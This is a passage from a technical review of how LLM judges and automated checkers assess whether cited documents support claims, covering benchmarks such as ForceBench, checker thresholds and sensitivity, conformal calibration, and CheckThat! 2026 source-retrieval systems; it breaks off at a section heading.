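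On factual support, the judges' F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) ranged from 0.65 for GPT-OSS 120B to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence intervals all overlapped, so the test doesn't show which judge was best. Their κ ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, higher than GPT-4o's 0.47 on the comparable two-way split, but these judges were tested on planted errors, while GPT-4o judged citations in ordinary answers.

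The judges caught most planted errors, rejecting about 86% of even the subtlest kinds. Their main fault was rejecting good citations. GPT-OSS 120B rejected 47% of these, and GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18%. The published scores imply that GPT-OSS 120B accepted about 2% of the bad citations and GPT-5.4-mini about 14%. Both therefore had a d′ of about 2.0 and differed almost entirely in their threshold for accepting a citation.

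The correct answers in this test also depended on LLMs. Six models labelled every item, and a human reviewer checked all their decisions and settled the 378 items on which the models disagreed. A reviewer who sees the models' answers first may be swayed by them, as the TREC assessors perhaps were. Two of the six models were also among the eight being tested.

The prompt allowed only 0 or 1, but in 29% of the contested decisions at least one of the six models gave the middle grade of 0.5.

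### When only the strength of the claim changes

A judge may recognise that a passage covers the right facts but miss that the claim overstates them. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ForceBench, a test that measures this. Each item has one passage and two claims, one that the passage supports and a slightly stronger one that it doesn't.

One passage says that Ebola's R₀, the average number of people each patient infects, "typically sits around 1.5 to 2.0". The careful claim repeats this range, and the stronger claim gives only 2.0. In other pairs, the stronger claim turns an association into a cause, "may have been" into "were", a finding about children into one about patients in general, or a count from 2019 into a current one. In the Eastgate example, passage A supports the claim that trips became six minutes shorter after the bus lane opened, but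 not the stronger claim that the bus lane made them shorter.

The judge scores the two claims in separate prompts. The monotonicity violation rate is the share of pairs in which the stronger claim scores at least as high as the careful one:

MVR = (number of pairs with *s*(stronger) ≥ *s*(careful)) / (number of pairs)

Labeling both Ebola claims "fully supported" is a violation, because the labels then give no reason to prefer the careful wording. The judge passes if it labels the stronger claim "partially supported".

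Two annotators reviewed every candidate pair, and the final test contained 198 pairs. It was run in May 2026 on four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash) with four versions of the prompt.

| Prompt | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Does the passage support the claim? | 47.2% |
| Does the passage license the claim exactly as worded? | 24.5% |
| Does the claim exceed the passage on any of five listed kinds of strength? | 24.5% |
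| Does the passage support the claim, with attention to fluency, source authority and similar qualities? | 50.9% |

Telling the judges to check the strength of the wording cut violations by almost half. Listing the kinds of overstatement didn't reduce violations further. The last prompt was a control, and its poor result suggests that longer criteria don't help unless they are relevant.

Almost all the violations with the third prompt were ties. That prompt produces only scores of 0 and 1, and the stronger claim scored 0.754 lower on average, so it must have beaten the careful claim in only about one of the 792 comparisons. The other 193 violations were scored as ties, including any with unreadable replies. The judges therefore hardly ever preferred the overstatement, but they often failed to score it lower. Because the scores came only from the final labels, the test doesn't show whether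 the probabilities behind the labels would have separated the two claims.

Wang and colleagues picked passages where a small change of wording would matter and ran each prompt once, so the 47% does not estimate how often judges miss overstatements in practice. The result does show that an ordinary "fully supported" label is weak evidence that a claim is as cautious as its source.

### Splitting the answer into small claims

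When a partial label hides which part of a sentence lacks support, a judge can split the sentence into claims and check each one. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested whether this improves three-level labels. One prompt had the judge split the answer into claims and check each against a reference text, and another had it judge the answer as a whole. A third had it split the reference instead and check whether the answer covered each part, and a fourth had it do both. All four prompts used the same models and texts, with 200 questions from each of three datasets.

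On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several answers, splitting the answer lowered all four models' accuracy by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with judging it whole. After splitting, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the answers that should have been labelled "partially supported", and Gemini Flash Lite 12.5%. Splitting the reference worked much better, with overall accuracy of 87–98% for the three models tested this way.

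The reason is that Zhang's test uses "partially supported" differently from the TREC tracks. In the TREC tracks, a partially supported answer contains something the passage doesn't back, whereas in Zhang's test it leaves out something the reference contains. Zhang made the partial answers from half of the correct material, so everything in them could be true, and a judge that checks each claim finds nothing wrong.

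Citation checking is closer to Zhang's third dataset, TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions that contradict the reference. Splitting the answer helped all four models there, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 points, and the gain was statistically significant for just two. None of the main datasets included an answer with one supported and one unsupported claim, the case that matters most for a TREC-style partial label. It is still unknown whether splitting helps with such answers.

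Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers by hand and disagreed with the dataset's labels on nine. All nine were ASQA answers labelled partial in the dataset, but Zhang labelled them supported because they were correct, though incomplete. Under Zhang's labels, splitting the answer did slightly better than judging it whole for each of the three models compared, and splitting the reference did worst. The differences amount to only a few answers, but they show that the best prompt can depend on what the labeller meant by "partial".

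### Single labels and averages

Errors on single citations partly cancel out over many answers. In *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, a shorter version of the TREC study, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) ranked the 45 submissions by average support score. GPT-4o's labels matched the unaided assessors' labels only 56% of the time, but their rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.88 when they scored each citation and 0.89 when they scored each sentence. For scores on single topics, τ fell to 0.47 and 0.54.

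Even a simple checker can rank systems fairly well. *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, by Tran, McCarthy and colleagues, describes a contest to predict how human assessors would rank the RAGTIME systems. The team's best entry used a small language model to decide whether each sentence followed from the first document it cited. It beat every other submitted entry, with a τ of 0.56, but its correlation with the human scores on individual topics was only 0.17.

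Absolute support labels are therefore reliable enough to compare systems that differ clearly over many answers. For a single citation, a "full support" label from a recent judge is useful evidence, but it can be wrong, especially when the claim might overstate its source. A "partial" label is not very informative until someone checks which part of the claim the document supports.

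## Five citation checkers, one set of answers

Audits of AI citations usually report the share of citations that the cited documents don't support. That share depends heavily on which checker is used. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (July 2026), Taewan Goo, Junsik Kim and colleagues ran five checkers over the same cited answers, and the share ranged from about 3% to about 18%.

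Four open models, two from Google's Gemma 4 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3.6, answered research questions from ScholarQABench that needed evidence from several papers. Each model used the published prompts of OpenScholar and PaperQA2, two systems that search the scientific literature and write cited answers, and also answered without either system. The researchers kept the retrieved passages fixed, so the results reflect how the models cite, not how well they search.

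The checkers work in quite different ways:

- AttrScore-3B is a model with 3 billion parameters that Yue and colleagues trained on existing data for question answering, fact-checking, inference and summarisation.
- DeBERTa-NLI is a natural-language-inference model, which means that its training taught it to decide whether one text follows from another.
- RAGAS has an LLM split an answer into separate statements and decide whether the context supports each one. Its score, as *Ragas* (2023) defines it, is the share of statements that pass.
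- GPT-4o and a post-hoc judge from OpenScholar complete the set.

AttrScore was the most lenient checker, marking about 3% of citations as unsupported in answers written without either literature system. DeBERTa-NLI was the strictest, at roughly 14–18%. Every checker found a few percentage points more unsupported citations in answers from the two literature systems, so the 3% and the 18% probably come from different pipelines. But on any one set of answers, the strictest figure was three to six times the most lenient. Two companies that report 4% and 15% unsupported citations could therefore have equally good systems.

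The unsupported rate also depends on how much of each passage the checker reads. AttrScore and DeBERTa-NLI read each passage in overlapping windows of 600 characters, and a claim passed if any window supported it. Goo and colleagues warn that checking only the start of each passage makes the unsupported rate several times higher.

### Similar sensitivity, different thresholds

Nobody labelled the deployed answers by hand, so their true rate of unsupported citations is unknown. To see what kind of errors the checkers make, Goo and colleagues tested them on 208 human-labelled claim-abstract pairs from SciFact.

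To build SciFact, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020, *Fact or Fiction*) had annotators turn sentences that cite a paper into short claims, without seeing the cited paper's abstract. To get claims that the abstracts contradict, an expert wrote negations of existing claims, avoiding giveaway words such as "not". A second person independently labelled 232 of the claim-abstract pairs, and agreement between the two sets of labels was κ = 0.75.

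In the checker test, the document supported the claim in 137 of the 208 pairs and contradicted it in the other 71. The negatives therefore resemble passage C in the Eastgate example, not passage B.

| Checker | Recall | Specificity | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 1.36 | −0.59 |
| OpenScholar post-hoc | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.37 | +0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.28 | +0.74 |
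| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 | 1.20 | +1.13 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 | 1.23 | +1.30 |

AttrScore is the SciFact checker from the earlier example. The paper reports recall and specificity but not d′ or *c*, which come from applying the signal detection formulas above to the unrounded rates.

Sensitivity (d′) hardly differs between the checkers in the table, while their thresholds vary by almost two units. There are too few negatives for the small differences in d′ to be meaningful. DeBERTa-NLI accepted two of the 71 contradicted claims, and its d′ would have been 1.51 if it had accepted one and 1.04 if it had accepted three. Its threshold would have stayed between 1.2 and 1.4 in either case. Most of the difference between the checkers' error rates therefore comes from their different thresholds.

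This calculation assumes that the evidence varies equally for supported and unsupported claims, which is only approximately right. Three of the checkers also gave continuous scores, and Goo and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve for each: 0.88 for AttrScore, 0.90 for DeBERTa-NLI and 0.87 for GPT-4o, with overlapping confidence intervals. If the variation were equal, the d′ values in the table would give areas of only 0.81 to 0.83. Either the variation differs, or the yes-or-no answers don't come from applying a single threshold to the scores. The measured areas don't depend on how the evidence is distributed, and they too suggest that the three checkers separate good citations from bad ones about equally well.

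A badly placed threshold can lose much of the information in a checker's scores when it turns them into yes-or-no answers. On a test with equal numbers of supported and contradicted claims, DeBERTa-NLI's yes-or-no answers would be right 61% of the time, but it would score a supported claim above a contradicted one 90% of the time. For AttrScore, the figures are 72% and 88%.

Changing the prompt can move a single checker's threshold. The prompt that the researchers adopted for AttrScore gave *c* = −0.59 on the 208 pairs, while a more standard prompt gave +0.04. On another 802 SciFact pairs, the values were −0.81 and −0.27. The adopted prompt was more lenient than the standard one by over half a unit both times. It raised sensitivity on the first set (1.36 against 0.92) but lowered it on the second (1.53 against 1.71).

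AttrScore's absolute results may make it look slightly better than it is. The paper's main text and supplement differ on which of the two sets the researchers used to choose the prompt, and Yue and colleagues list SciFact among the model's training data.

Most of these checkers are old by 2026 standards, but newer models can have the same problem. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot test in which four commercial models judged whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. No model labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI with any of the five prompts tested. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings separated the two kinds of message fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the prompt. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings instead ordered the messages backwards, with areas of 0.20 to 0.34, which no change of threshold can fix.

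### Agreement on which citations to flag

Two checkers that flag different numbers of citations might still agree about which ones are worst. Goo and colleagues tested this on 300 citations from the deployed answers, using the three checkers that give continuous scores. The published shares imply that AttrScore flagged 13 of the 300, GPT-4o 20 and DeBERTa-NLI 53.

They measured agreement separately for each verdict. For flags, agreement is twice the number of citations that both checkers flagged, divided by the total number of flags from the two. AttrScore and DeBERTa-NLI both flagged the same nine citations, so their agreement was 18/66, or 0.27. The other two pairs of checkers both had 0.30. For "supported" verdicts, the same measure was between 0.90 and 0.96.

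The second range is less impressive than it looks because most citations got a "supported" from every checker. If each checker had placed its flags at random, agreement on "supported" would still be 0.87 to 0.94, while agreement on flags would be only 0.05 to 0.10. The checkers therefore shared some idea of what a bad citation looks like, but not enough to rely on one checker's list of flagged citations.

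Thresholds don't explain all of this. If the checkers differed only in strictness, a strict one would flag every citation that a lenient one did. DeBERTa-NLI flagged nine of the 13 citations that AttrScore flagged and 11 of the 20 that GPT-4o flagged. Comparing AttrScore with GPT-4o is a better test, because they flagged similar numbers. Their agreement could have been as high as 0.79 but was 0.30, although with so few flags the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.50. So the threshold accounts for most of the gap in the overall rates, but two checkers with the same flag rate may still disagree about which citations are bad, because at a sensitivity of 1.3 each makes many mistakes of its own.

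The SciFact error rates also can't be used to correct the deployed rates. GPT-4o rejected 54% of the supported claims in SciFact but flagged only 7% of the 300 deployed citations. The deployed citations were probably much easier to check, since the models had the passages in context as they wrote, while SciFact's claim writers had not seen the abstracts. Goo and colleagues attribute most of the rise from 3% to 18% to strict checkers rejecting good citations. This is plausible, but it is hard to tell how much of the rise it explains without human labels on the deployed answers.

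*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) found a similar gap when it used two checkers on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search feature. MiniCheck, a model built to check facts against documents, found 28.8% of the claims unsupported, and GPT-4o-mini found 11.0%. Both checkers flagged the same 8.7%. Strictness explains more of the disagreement here, because MiniCheck also flagged about four-fifths of the claims that GPT-4o-mini did. Both checkers found the highest unsupported rate in answers about finance (37.5% and 13.5%), so the ranking of topics may be more reliable than either rate.

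Among the eight recent judges that Leung and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were the pair with the lowest agreement (77%) and the largest difference in pass rates (49% and 28%).

### Finding the passage that supports the claim

When a citation fails the check, another of the supplied passages may support the claim. Finding that passage is a selection task, and Goo and colleagues tested several methods for it on QASA, a set of questions about research papers. For each of 1,375 answers, people had labelled the passage that supports it. A random guess would find this passage 3% of the time, which implies about 30 candidates per answer.

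| Method | Right passage ranked first | Right passage in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B chooses | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-4-31B chooses | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Word matching (BM25) | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Highest AttrScore score | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.6-35B chooses | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.6-27B chooses | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Random guess | 0.03 | – |

AttrScore scored every passage separately, while the other four models chose among the passages. Comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the question, because AttrScore is also a different model, about a tenth of the size of the others. The two Gemma models did better than AttrScore and the two Qwen models did worse, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the kind of question. For the fair test described earlier, Gemma would have had to score the passages separately as well.

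BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight, did better than three of the five models at no cost. It succeeds when an answer repeats the words of its source. On the half of the items with the most word overlap, BM25 and Gemma-4-26B both found the right passage 89% of the time. On the quarter with the least overlap, BM25 found it 30% of the time and Gemma found it 53% of the time.

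However, word matching can't distinguish support from contradiction. In SciFact, claims shared almost as many words with the abstracts that contradicted them (an overlap of 0.055) as with those that supported them (0.064). In the Eastgate example, BM25 would probably rank passage C first because it repeats the phrase "the average trip from Eastgate to the station", even though it then says that nothing changed. AttrScore separates supported and contradicted claims much better, with mean scores on SciFact of 0.83 and 0.50 respectively.

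Goo and colleagues therefore use BM25 to propose a passage and AttrScore to check it before the system changes the citation. In one deployed answer, the citation for a claim that certain attacks "are used to identify sensitive information leakage" pointed to a passage saying only that word embeddings learn from potentially sensitive data. BM25 found a different passage, about how much information models leak, including through an attack that reveals whether a record was in the training data. AttrScore accepted this passage, and the system moved the citation to it.

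Such repairs were not typical. For most of the deployed claims that really were unsupported, none of the supplied passages would have worked, but a selection prompt without a "none" option would have produced a choice anyway. In another example, an answer claimed that unsupervised fine-tuning may need further alignment to work best, but its source only compared fine-tuning with retrieval. No other passage made the claim, so the system marked the citation as unverified and left the sentence for a person to review.

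### Setting the threshold from human labels

Since a checker's own threshold is somewhat arbitrary, Goo and colleagues propose setting it from human labels. Their method, split conformal calibration, starts with *n* citations that people have labelled unsupported. The checker scores them, and the user puts the scores in order from lowest to highest. To catch a share 1 − α of unsupported citations, the user takes the score at position

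*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The system then flags every citation with that score or less.

This works because, if a new unsupported citation comes from the same population as the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the *n* + 1 positions among theirs. The chance that it lands at or below position *k* is at least *k*/(*n* + 1), and the formula sets *k* so that this is at least 1 − α. With 25 labelled citations and a target of 90%, *k* is 24, so the expected catch rate is 24/26, or 92%. The researchers found the same rate in repeated trials, whereas taking the 90th percentile of the 25 scores caught only 85% of unsupported citations. With 200 labelled citations, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

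The guarantee requires neither normal curves nor a good checker. A poor checker will still catch 90% of the bad citations, but only by flagging a lot of good ones too. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from any particular set may catch fewer than 90%.

The researchers first calibrated AttrScore's threshold on QASA, using passages from the right paper that didn't answer the question as the unsupported cases. The threshold caught 90% of these in held-out QASA items, as intended. On the deployed answers, it flagged 2.5% of citations in the plain answers, 3.3% with OpenScholar and 6.1% with PaperQA2, which would be few enough for someone to review.

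But the same threshold caught only 37% of the 71 contradicted claims in SciFact (confidence interval 26% to 48%). Raising the target to 98% on QASA raised the catch rate on SciFact to only 61%. The QASA passages had an average score of 0.20, so a threshold of 0.42 caught nine in ten. The contradicted SciFact claims averaged 0.50, and most scored above the threshold. The formula worked as designed, but the labelled citations no longer came from the same population as the ones being checked. Goo and colleagues describe the SciFact cases as close to the hardest that a deployed system would meet, so the catch rate in practice is probably between 37% and 90%.

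Calibrating on the harder cases brings the catch rate back to 90%, but it raises the threshold to 0.83, and the system then flags about 46% of the deployed citations. A better threshold can't make up for limited sensitivity. In the simple model with equal curves, a checker with a d′ of 1.36 that catches 90% of bad citations must also flag 47% of good ones.

*Pause and Reflect* (2026) reports a similar failure in a different task, where a model decides whether to answer a question or abstain. With thresholds calibrated on an easier dataset, two models had error rates several times the target on a harder one. Recalibrating on 25 labelled questions from the harder dataset brought errors back under control in every case, though the models then answered fewer questions.

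For citations, Goo and colleagues recommend labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the system that the checker will monitor. This sample would miss unsupported citations that the checker scored highly, because those never get flagged, so the new threshold would probably still be too low. A random sample avoids the problem but takes much more work. If 5% of a system's citations are unsupported, people would have to label about 4,000 to find 200 unsupported ones.

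## Picking the supporting document from a set

A system that only has to find the best source for a claim doesn't need a threshold, or the labelling required to set a good one. Goo and colleagues used selection to look for replacement passages. CheckThat! 2026, a fact-checking contest at the CLEF conference, tested it on a larger scale. In one of its tasks, 37 teams tried to find the scientific paper behind a post on X.

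The posts are in English, German or French, and the collection holds 10,000 papers in English. Only one paper is counted as correct for each post. For example, one post reports that a Monash University study in the journal *Antiviral Research* found that a single dose of ivermectin could stop the coronavirus growing in cell culture. The post has no link, so the system has to work out which paper it refers to.

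The contest scored systems by mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. For each post, a system gets 1 point if it ranks the right paper first, ½ if it ranks it second, and so on down to ⅕ for fifth place and 0 for anything lower. The MRR is the average over the posts.

### An LLM judge for disagreements

*MEVER AT CHECKTHAT! 2026* (Bakagianni and Papadopoulos, 2026) describes a three-stage system. A retriever converts the post and every paper into lists of numbers and selects the 20 papers whose numbers are most similar to the post's. A reranker then processes the post together with each of these papers and scores how well they match. If the retriever and the reranker rank the same paper first, the system accepts it. Otherwise, an LLM judge receives a shortlist of the reranker's top papers, plus the retriever's first choice if it isn't already there.

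The judge is used only when the retriever and reranker disagree, because their shared choice is usually right when they agree. They agreed on 60.6% of the posts in the development set, and their choice was right for 84.5% of those posts. A judge would have few errors to fix in those cases and might overturn some right answers.

Bakagianni and Papadopoulos tested three prompts with Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, to find a good one. They used German posts where the first two stages disagreed and the shortlist contained the right paper.

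| Method | Right paper chosen | Number of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Selection prompt | 52.3% | 45 |
| Listwise prompt | 48.8% | 42 |
| "Pairwise" prompt | 44.2% | 38 |
| Reranker alone | 40.7% | 35 |

The paper gives only the percentages. The numbers of posts are inferred from them, since all four percentages fit a test of 86 posts.

The selection prompt, called "direct classification" in the paper, tells the model to act as a scientific fact-checker and choose the candidate paper with the strongest evidence for the claim. It gives each candidate's letter, title and shortened abstract, but not its authors. The model replies with only a letter. In an earlier trial, accuracy was 73% whether or not the prompt asked for a reason.

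The listwise prompt requires a complete ranking, though only the top-ranked paper counts here. Its first instruction is to rank the papers by how well they support the claim, but its final instruction is to rank them by relevance, which is a different criterion.

The "pairwise" prompt shows the model the whole shortlist at once rather than two papers at a time, with the reranker's top result as Paper A. The model first has to decide whether Paper A adequately supports the claim, and then whether any of Papers B to E is clearly better. If none is, it keeps A. This favours Paper A, even though it was the wrong choice for 59% of these posts, so the result was unsurprisingly close to the reranker's own.

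Bakagianni and Papadopoulos conclude that LLMs choose evidence more reliably when they make a simple choice than when they rank. The test is too small to show this. The selection prompt beat the listwise prompt by three posts, a gap that can't be statistically significant whatever the individual answers were. Its lead of seven over the "pairwise" prompt would be significant only if the two prompts had different outcomes on nine posts or fewer. The test also covered only one language and one model. It had no yes-or-no prompt, so it can't show whether choosing a paper works better than judging each paper separately.

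The final system used GPT-5.5 as the judge, which improved the ranking in all three languages.

| Language | MRR without the judge | MRR with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.671 | 0.717 |
| German | 0.598 | 0.660 |
| French | 0.728 | 0.777 |

These gains are equivalent to moving the right paper from second place to first for 9–12% of posts. Part of the gain came from using a stronger model. In a separate comparison on the German posts, the system scored 0.653 with GPT-5.5 and 0.618 with Llama 3 70B. Bakagianni and Papadopoulos didn't repeat the prompt test with GPT-5.5, so the three prompts might rank differently with a current model. On the contest's test posts, the system scored 0.684 and came sixth.

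The judge had no "none" option, so it had to pick a wrong paper for the roughly 15% of development posts whose paper wasn't among the retriever's top 20. This doesn't lower the contest score, because the ranking was already wrong for those posts, but the missing option would matter in a citation check.

### Asking the same model both questions

No one seems to have published the fair test described earlier for support, in which only the question changes. *Scientific Claim-Source Retrieval Revisited* (Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It used the 4,993 development posts from the same contest and had three LLMs reorder the same ten papers for each post in two ways.

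In the first method, the LLM splits the post into separate facts and decides whether each paper supports each fact. This is an absolute question because each verdict concerns one paper. The papers are then ranked by the share of facts they support. In the second method, the LLM receives all ten papers and picks one. That paper moves to the top, and the others stay in the same order.

| Model | MRR before the LLM | Judging papers separately | Choosing one paper |
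|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.733 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.733 | 0.731 | 0.745 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.733 | 0.735 | 0.758 |

Judging each paper separately hardly changed the ranking with any of the three models. Picking from the set improved it with two of them, Gemma and Kimi. Kimi's gain over the original ranking was about the same as moving the right paper from second place to first for 5% of posts. Standard deviations across three runs were below 0.004, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain either gain.

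The theory predicts this result when separate verdicts discard fine differences. If a post contains three facts, a paper can score only 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so ten papers will produce many ties. The study doesn't report how often papers tied, but ties would explain why the separate verdicts helped so little.

However, the two prompts differed in more than the kind of question. *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), the same team's paper on its contest entry, prints the selection prompt in full. The model has to check whether a candidate paper's title appears almost word for word in the post, whether the abstract supports the claim, and whether the population, place and treatment match. It also has to discard papers with contradictory conclusions. A matching title is a good clue to which paper a post is about, but it isn't evidence of support. The fact-by-fact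 method didn't include these checks, so they may account for some of the gain.

The contest's scoring also favours asking the judge to choose one paper. Suppose three of the ten papers report the finding in the post. A perfect judge of support would say yes to all three, but the contest accepts only the paper that the post refers to, so the judge would lose points for the tie even though all three answers were correct.

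Many claims may well have suitable sources other than the one originally cited. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave LLM agents 130 excerpts from computer science papers, each with one citation missing, and had them search for the missing paper. With GPT-4o, the agent found the original citation 45.1% of the time. Counting alternatives that human experts had accepted raised the figure to 62.9%. A test that accepts only one answer can therefore make a judge look much worse at finding support than it is.

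### Separate scores in the winning systems

Asking about each document separately can work very well if the system keeps a fine-grained score. The ten papers in the experiment above came from Qwen3-Reranker-8B, which scores papers one at a time. It had already raised the MRR from 0.633 to 0.733. That gain was four times what Kimi added by choosing among the ten, though the reranker also had more room for improvement.

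In the contest entry, Schreieder and colleagues asked this reranker whether each paper provided enough evidence to "support or strongly relate to" the post, so the yes-or-no question covered relevance as well as support. To order 100 papers, the ranking must use the strength of each answer, such as the model's probability of saying yes. Reranking raised the MRR from 0.639 to 0.742. Kimi then chose one of the top ten papers, which raised the MRR to 0.765. The system won the contest with 0.763 on the test posts.

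The winning system therefore used both kinds of question. The reranker scored each of 100 papers separately to narrow them to ten, and the more expensive model made the final choice from those ten.

Even whole-number grades can help. In *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026*, Rashid, Baniya and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B grade each of 50 papers from 0 to 10 on how likely the post was to be about that paper. The earlier ranking broke ties. On the English test posts, the MRR rose from 0.558 to 0.644, which put the team 11th in English. The grading took 303,800 prompts and about 11 hours on two graphics processors, whereas a selection prompt over ten papers runs once per post. Rashid and colleagues didn't try selection with the same model, so their lower score can't be attributed to the kind of question.

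In *Are Large Language Models Good at Utility Judgments?*, Zhang, de Rijke and colleagues (2024) asked the same models both kinds of question, but about usefulness instead of support. They gave ChatGPT and four smaller models a question and ten passages, and had each model judge whether a passage would help answer the question. The models saw the passages one at a time with a yes-or-no prompt, two at a time, or all together. The wrong passages included hard negatives made by changing the answer in the right passage to a false one.

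They report that showing all the passages together can work better than the other two methods, but the models were sensitive to where the right passage came in the list. To reduce this effect, they asked several times and combined the answers. These models are very old by 2026 standards. Also, a passage can help answer a question without fully supporting any particular claim.

The *CiteGuard* paper also tested GPT-4o as an ordinary citation judge. It accepted only 16–17% of the correct citations with the abstract and 36–38% with the full text, but everything it accepted was correct, so its threshold looks very strict. GPT-4o found the original papers 45.1% of the time, which suggests that it could often recognise a source it would have refused to approve. The comparison is loose, though, because the search agent could look for more context and search inside papers.

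### Claims that need more than one source

A prompt that asks the judge to pick one document fails when the evidence is spread across several. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch et al., 2026) gives the example of a claim that the album "Telos" was by a band formed in New York City. One source sentence identifies the band as Forevermore, and another says the band is from Indianapolis. Neither sentence refutes the claim alone, so a judge that sees them separately should answer that neither settles it, and a judge that has to pick one will leave out half of the evidence.

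Alt and colleagues tried repeated selection, in which the model picks the most informative sentence, then the best addition to what it has already picked, and so on. They compared this with ranking all the sentences at once on 1,000 claims from three fact-checking datasets. Their main score measures how soon a reader who goes down the list has enough evidence:

score = 1 / (sentences read − smallest number needed + 1)

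If the claim about "Telos" needs two sentences and the second one is ranked third, the score is 1/(3 − 2 + 1) = 0.5. Repeated selection generally put a complete set of evidence earlier in the list, which suggests it is a better way to use selection when one source isn't enough. Both methods are comparative, so this doesn't show how either would compare with separate verdicts.

### Citation masking and recovery

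A judge can also keep the document fixed and choose among sentences. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025) do this in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, using a method they call citation masking and recovery. An LLM writes a short explanation of why a claim is true or false, citing numbered passages of evidence. The researchers remove the citation markers for one passage, and an annotator has to find every sentence that should cite it, or answer that none should. If the annotator picks the sentences that originally had the marker, that suggests the explanation cited the passage correctly.

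In the paper's example, the claim is that Facebook will donate a dollar every time somebody shares a photograph of a sick boy. According to passage 9, Facebook doesn't make donations based on shares or comments. The explanation calls the claim false, repeats this point and cites passage 9, then describes such posts as a long-running scam that may look harmless at first.

With the marker for passage 9 removed, the annotator in the example picks two sentences, the one about donations and the one about looking harmless. If *M* is the set of sentences that lost their marker and *P* is the set that the annotator picks, the scores are:

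precision = |*M* ∩ *P*| / |*P*| = 1/2

recall = |*M* ∩ *P*| / |*M*| = 1/1

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2/3

The vertical bars mean the number of sentences in a set, and *M* ∩ *P* is the set of sentences in both *M* and *P*. The annotator found the right sentence, so recall is perfect, but the extra sentence halves the precision.

Xing and colleagues used 100 claims from PolitiHop, a collection of fact-checked political claims. Three models wrote the explanations, using evidence that either people or the model itself had selected. Five annotators then worked on each explanation, with these average F1 scores:

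| Model that wrote the explanation | People selected the evidence | The model selected the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

A good citation can still get a low score, because the writing prompt told the models to cite each passage only once, even though a passage can support several sentences. For example, Passage 9 also supports the opening sentence that calls the Facebook claim false, so an annotator who picked that sentence would lose precision for a reasonable answer.

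Annotators could also find the right sentence without judging support. The other markers stayed visible, and the writing prompt told the models not to cite several passages in one sentence, so a sentence with no marker was a likely answer regardless of its content. An LLM might rely on this, though the annotator in the example doesn't seem to have done so.

To automate the task, the researchers showed LLMs the passage and all the sentences at once and asked for the numbers of the matching sentences, or −1 if there were none. They also tried two entailment models, which judged each sentence separately. The LLMs agreed with the human annotators much more closely than the entailment models did, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

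| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 |
| Five other LLMs | 0.51–0.59 |
| TRUE (entailment model) | 0.34 |
| DeBERTa (entailment model) | 0.29 |

The measure is fairly generous because the researchers pooled the five annotators' picks and treated all picks outside *M* as the same. An LLM and a person who chose different wrong sentences would still count as agreeing.

The gap between the LLMs and the entailment models doesn't isolate the effect of comparing sentences either, since the models also differ in training and often in size. Xing and colleagues attribute the gap to context, because an entailment model receives each sentence alone while an LLM receives the whole explanation. The study didn't test an LLM that judged one sentence at a time with the whole explanation in view, which would have separated the effect of context from that of comparing sentences.

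Another weakness of choosing among sentences is that a vague sentence can beat the others because it would fit almost anything. For passage A about the Eastgate buses, a judge could pick "the bus lane made a difference" over a precise sentence about journey times. Choosing among documents doesn't have this weakness, because a vague claim helps all the documents about equally. Good results at choosing sentences may therefore not carry over to choosing documents.

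Because the judge can pick any number of sentences, it also needs a threshold. On GPT-4's explanations with human-selected evidence, GPT-4 as a judge had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.96, so it found nearly all the original sentences but added many others. GPT-3.5 had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.88. It recovered the original citations better than GPT-4 or the human annotators did, even though it agreed with the annotators less than GPT-4 did.

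The results depended heavily on which LLM checked the cited passages in these explanations. With a passing F1 of 0.6, GPT-4 found that 31% of the explanations cited their evidence accurately throughout, while GPT-3.5 found that 66% did.

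## Rating scales and comparisons in document ranking

Researchers have been comparing absolute and comparative questions for longer in search than in citation checking. A search system typically uses a method that needs little compute, such as BM25, to find about 100 documents for a query. A language model then reranks them, either by rating each document separately or by comparing documents with each other.

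### Relevance and support

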